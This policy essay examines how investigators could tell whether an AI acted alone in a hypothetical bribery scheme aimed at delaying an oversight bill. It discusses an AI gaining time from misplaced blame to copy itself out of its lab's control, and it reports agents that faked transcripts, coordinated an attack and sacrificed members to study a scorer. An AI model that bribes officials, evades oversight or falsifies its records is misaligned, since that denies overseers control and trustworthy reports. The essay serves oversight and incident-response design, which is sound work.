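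Ukraine's security service (the SSU, or SBU) has arrested more than 800 Ukrainians in two years for crimes committed on Russian orders, according to The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025). In several of those cases, investigators say, the recruiter claimed to be from the SSU itself. SSU (2026) reports that the agency and the police had uncovered dozens of such attempts that year, but does not give the number that succeeded. In one case, a man who had served in Ukraine's forces allegedly believed that the SSU had ordered him to kill an enemy spotter. The SSU says that the target was a Ukrainian commander and the order came from Russia's FSB.

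The SSU is a party to the war and has an interest in showing Russia at its worst. The recruits also have a strong interest in saying that someone deceived them, because the alternative is to admit treason. Even so, many separate cases are better evidence than one article with anonymous sources, and they make it fairly clear that people will do serious things for an employer they have misidentified.

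Such recruits can mislead investigators without lying. The consultancy's director might pass a lie detector test while insisting that she worked for investors. If someone had told the union official in confidence that the money came from a foreign government, he could sincerely confess to helping that government. From testimony like this, investigators can learn what the recruiter wanted the recruit to believe, but much less about who the recruiter was.

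### What the AI stands to gain and lose

Misplaced blame mainly gives the AI more time. It stays in service while lawyers argue about the lab's managers or diplomats argue about the shell company. Investigators in two hostile countries keep their records from each other, so neither side sees the whole pattern of payments. The oversight bill may also stay delayed, since legislators who suspect one another of taking bribes will find it hard to pass anything.

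But exposure would already have set the AI back considerably. The consultancy would close, the aides would lose their jobs, and banks would freeze whatever accounts they could find, even if nobody knew who the client was. An AI that understood its position would much prefer that the payments had gone unnoticed.

A quarrel also brings in investigators. Prosecutors who believe the lab's managers are guilty will demand the agent's logs and payment records, which could also incriminate the AI. Counter-intelligence officers who suspect the rival state will trace the money too. Suppose routine audits had a 2% chance each month of revealing the AI's bribery, and these investigations together raised it to 10%. Over a year, the chance of discovery would rise from about 22% to about 72%. In that case, the quarrel might prevent a shutdown early in the year but lead to the AI's exposure before the year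 ends.

The people wrongly under suspicion would have the strongest reason to investigate. If Perry's sources are right, officials produced the memos about Mossad while checking an accusation against the CIA. A lab manager facing prison would want to search the company's servers for proof that no human gave the order, and an innocent foreign government might eventually decide that opening the shell company's bank records was better than years of sanctions.

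Some responses would hurt the AI whoever people blamed. A lab that feared further charges might switch off the agent, cancel its payment cards and require a human to approve every transfer. A government that suspected foreign spies might order companies to check who controlled their accounts and cut off any system they could not vouch for. An AI would find these measures just as hard to get round as the managers or spies they were meant to stop. A serious international conflict could also damage the data centres and power supplies the AI needed.

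Finally, the camps might learn that they had been fighting over something an AI did. Perry's sources said that President Bush was furious when he heard about the Israeli operation. According to a summary of Perry's report by JMCC, a Palestinian media organisation, the affair preceded a cut in joint American and Israeli intelligence programmes under President Obama. Those two governments were allies with many reasons to forgive each other, but an AI caught letting two countries come close to a conflict would have little support in either. The bloc that had wanted sanctions might push hardest to shut it down.

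How much the AI gains overall depends on what it can do before that happens. A few months would help it little if it could run only on the lab's servers, where its managers could still stop it. They could help it a lot if it was close to having a copy running elsewhere, because a coalition that formed after that might be unable to shut the copy down.

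## What could correct a mistaken first explanation

Suppose the AI in the consultancy case did act alone, but for a month most people have blamed the lab's managers or the rival state. They will change their minds only if somebody finds evidence that points to the AI much more strongly than to any human, and only if they trust whoever presents it. The evidence also has to reach them before they have charged a manager, imposed sanctions or fought an election on their first theory, because after that, changing their minds would mean admitting a serious mistake.

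### Why people keep using information they know is false

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the classic experiments on this problem in 1994. Participants read short messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions, such as why the fire had produced so much smoke. Many still relied on the paint and the gas, even when they remembered the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. An immediate correction worked no better than one that came later in the story, but giving participants evidence of another cause, such as arson, helped.

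A 2012 review by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found that a simple retraction typically only halves the number of times people refer to the false information.

If a court acquitted the lab's managers, many people would still think of them as bribers, because somebody must have paid the aides and an acquittal doesn't explain who. Examiners would do more to correct that belief by publishing a full account of how the AI came to want the bill delayed, found the consultancy and moved the money.

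Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, false information kept a small influence after a correction (a correlation of −0.05, where 0 would mean no remaining influence). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from whoever had spread the false information. They worked less well when people had heard the false claim many times or from a credible source. The politician who first accused the lab's managers might therefore be the best person to clear them, but would be reluctant to do so after repeating the accusation for a month.

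When someone corrects a mistaken explanation, their trustworthiness can matter more than their expertise. In 2013, Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci tested corrections to a story about a politician suspected of taking bribes. A correction from a trustworthy source reduced people's reliance on the accusation, while one from a source who had only expertise reduced it much less.

People also believe false information more firmly once they have come up with their own reasons for it, and a month of political argument would encourage them to find such reasons. But corrections seldom make matters worse. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 participants, and none made people believe the false claim more strongly.

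To accept that the AI acted alone, people would also have to accept a partly scientific claim about what such systems can do. It's unclear how well corrections work on scientific topics. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Chan and Albarracín write in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that they combined studies of several kinds of correction. Their average may therefore be a poor guide to how well one detailed, well-documented correction would work.

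### A forged clue at the Winter Olympics

Experts can also be wrong at first because someone has planted evidence. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer wiped files on computers that supported the Winter Olympics. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses and also tried to mislead investigators in other ways. Some security researchers noticed similarities to the work of Chinese hacking groups and of Lazarus, a group that American officials link to North Korea.

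Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then found what looked like much better evidence. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden list of the tools used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware, as if the same people had built both on the same system.

But the header didn't match the rest of the file. It listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s, while the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out. The program's start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. Kaspersky's analysts concluded that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus malware to mislead investigators. They also found another copy of the wiper, apparently built after the attack on the hotels, with a genuine header. The attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot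 to fake it.

The analysts had noticed the match on 13 February but did not name Lazarus because it seemed too good to be true. Later that month, according to SecurityWeek's *Russia Hacked Olympics Computers, Turned Blame on North Korea*, American intelligence sources told the *Washington Post* that Russian military spies were responsible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced an indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, 32 months after the attack. Two of them had allegedly developed parts of Olympic Destroyer. No court has tested the charges at a trial. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) also accused the GRU of posing as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

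The evidence that the header was forged was in the malware itself, so any specialist with a copy could repeat Kaspersky's test instead of trusting its conclusion. Little of the evidence in a bribery case would be this easy to check, because banks and labs keep their records private.

Disproving the link to Lazarus also did not identify the culprit. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* said the question was still open in 2018, although the company's researchers had seen a Russian-speaking group use some of the same services. Similarly, proof that someone had planted the shell company to implicate the rival state would clear that government of one suspicion, but the lab, a client or the AI could still have planted it.

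### What outside investigators found at OpenAI

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, examining the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 on the third visit, including some they had already seen. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

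According to early accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to their tests. Wijk and colleagues found that this was not their main motive. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the answers. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

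About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their own runs early so that the rest could learn about the scoring. If a group like this ran a bribery scheme, investigators might never find one agent that had decided to pay.

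At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, because the agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Even so, an agent could use the same trick to pay a bribe while its transcript showed a routine invoice check.

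The investigators had to delegate much of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. They found that it often sided with the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A team investigating bribery could have a second model, preferably from another lab, examine the same records. Team members could then read any disputed passages themselves.

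The investigators examined the agents' instructions, which told them to use only one specified weakness in each target program. Examiners in the consultancy case would also need to check the agent's instructions, to see whether anyone had told it to pay the aides. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI withheld some details about how it had trained the main model. An investigation with the same limits would probably miss a manager who had trained the AI to favour the company so strongly that it would pay the aides without being told to.

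### Whether the findings changed the debate

By September, commentators were treating the agents' behaviour as a sign that future systems might be hard to control, according to The Indian Express. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had earlier doubted that more capable models would necessarily escape human control, conceded that companies had applied basic safeguards less well than the two had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

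It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the investigation. OpenAI published its own report at about the same time, disclosed six more incidents in September, and joined the calls for a slowdown. American officials also kept blaming OpenAI's management, which they could reasonably do without disputing the investigators' findings.

The investigation is a weak test of whether outsiders can overturn a first explanation, because OpenAI had admitted its models' role five weeks before the report came out and hardly anyone claimed that a human had ordered the attack. In the consultancy case, many people would believe that a human had given the order, and the examiners would have to persuade them otherwise.

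### Examiners who need the lab's permission

OpenAI chose the dates covered by *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, agreed its seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the report's LessWrong post called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law to compel companies if they refused.

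This criticism is weakest where the findings embarrassed OpenAI. Investigators who wanted to please their host would hardly have publicised a coordinated attack by 700 of its agents. But the most important finding in the consultancy case might be that no manager ordered the bribes, which the lab would welcome.

That finding would be much weaker evidence to someone who distrusts the examiners. In the earlier example, it favoured blaming the AI over blaming the developer by 16 to 1. Someone who thinks dependent examiners would clear a guilty lab 40% of the time would put that ratio at only 2 to 1 and end up roughly undecided between the two.

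Examiners could earn more trust if the accusers had a say in choosing them. Each party might nominate one, and a judge might decide what the examiners could ask and what the lab could redact. The examiners should also use records from outside the lab, such as the bank's list of payments and the email company's copies of the messages, because the lab's managers could not easily have altered them.

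Such an inquiry might take too long to stop people settling on the wrong culprit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the question of whether training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. METR suggests publishing a narrower investigation first, so the public gets basic facts sooner. In the consultancy case, an early report could list every payment and instruction found so far and leave motive for later.

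### Evaluators inside the labs, and better records

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both promises are voluntary. Evaluators who already worked inside a lab would know its systems and might see the records before anyone had a reason to change them. But if these evaluators had failed to notice the AI paying aides for a year, they would have their own reputations to protect. Someone else should therefore lead the inquiry, though the evaluators would be valuable witnesses.

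Protected logs would reduce the need to trust anyone at the lab. Software can turn each day's records into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the lab gave each day's hash to an outside body, examiners could later detect any editing. The hash would not reveal an entry that was false from the start, like the faked results in the OpenAI transcripts, so examiners would still have to compare the log with the bank's records. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also leaves the logs with the companies.

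Mandatory incident reports could reveal the facts sooner. A California law in force since January 2026 gives the largest developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. In the Medicare portal incident, OpenAI would have warned the victim about two weeks earlier under a 15-day deadline for telling victims.

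However, bribery might not count as a reportable incident. California's definition depends largely on death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, and a lab's lawyers could argue that payments to a few aides involved none of these. Legislators could close this gap by requiring labs to report any unauthorised payment by an AI to a public official, though a lab could report only the payments it discovered.

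### The US-China channel for AI incidents

A lab's openness is not enough when the evidence is in another country. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel could help if the rival state in the consultancy case were China and the AI had acted alone. American officials could privately ask for the shell company's bank records before accusing anyone, and Chinese officials could check whether the same AI had paid people in their own ministries.

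The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asking what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end. The two presidents do not appear to have agreed on either point at their November meeting in Shenzhen. Xi Jinping did call for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the presidents also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this.

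If the two governments designed the hotline for cyberattacks, it might not cover bribery. A guilty government could also use it to lie. The hotline would help much more if officials had already agreed which records each side would hand over and how quickly. That agreement may be difficult to reach while relations between the US and China are strained. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US limits on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains. The officials in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis, so that both sides would be used to discussing the threat.

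### Steps that suit any culprit

Some measures can start before anyone knows who was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that RAND's players looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever had launched the cyberattack. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

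The equivalents for bribery would cut off the money and the agents, and take back whatever the bribes had bought.

| Step | If the AI acted alone | If a human directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the logs and bank records | Preserves evidence of the AI's reasoning | Preserves evidence of any order |
| Freeze the accounts of the consultancy and the shell company | The AI loses this source of money | The briber loses it too |
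| Suspend the agents that handled the payments | Stops the scheme, unless a copy runs elsewhere | Removes a tool that the briber could replace |
| Take the aides off the oversight bill and restart its timetable | The AI loses the delay it paid for | The lab, client or foreign state loses it |

Securing the records should come before suspending the agent, because an agent that learned of its suspension might try to alter them. Restarting the bill is the closest equivalent to strengthening infrastructure, since it makes the same bribe less worthwhile next time.

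Suppose that suspending the agents would prevent 90% of future bribes if the AI had acted alone, but only 40% if a human had directed it, because the human could find another way to pay. After the account trail, the investigator estimated a 21% chance that the AI had acted alone, and so would expect the suspension to prevent about half of future bribes. Even a prosecutor who was certain of the managers' guilt would expect it to prevent 40% of them, and so would have a reason to support it.

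"No-regret" is a slight exaggeration, because these steps can harm people who had no part in the bribery. A hospital might use the same model to schedule operations, and the shell company might owe money to innocent suppliers. RAND's players faced a similar problem and wanted to know whether they could shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down all of them. Legislators could limit the suspension to agents that can send money or contact officials, so the hospital could keep its scheduling software.

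They could also make the suspension expire after 60 days unless they voted to renew it. The outside investigators at OpenAI published their report four weeks after agreeing on its terms, so a first report on the bribes could be ready before that vote. People who still blamed the managers or the rival state could support the first 60 days without giving up their theory. But they might let the suspension lapse if the report was late, and an AI would then get its accounts back just by waiting.
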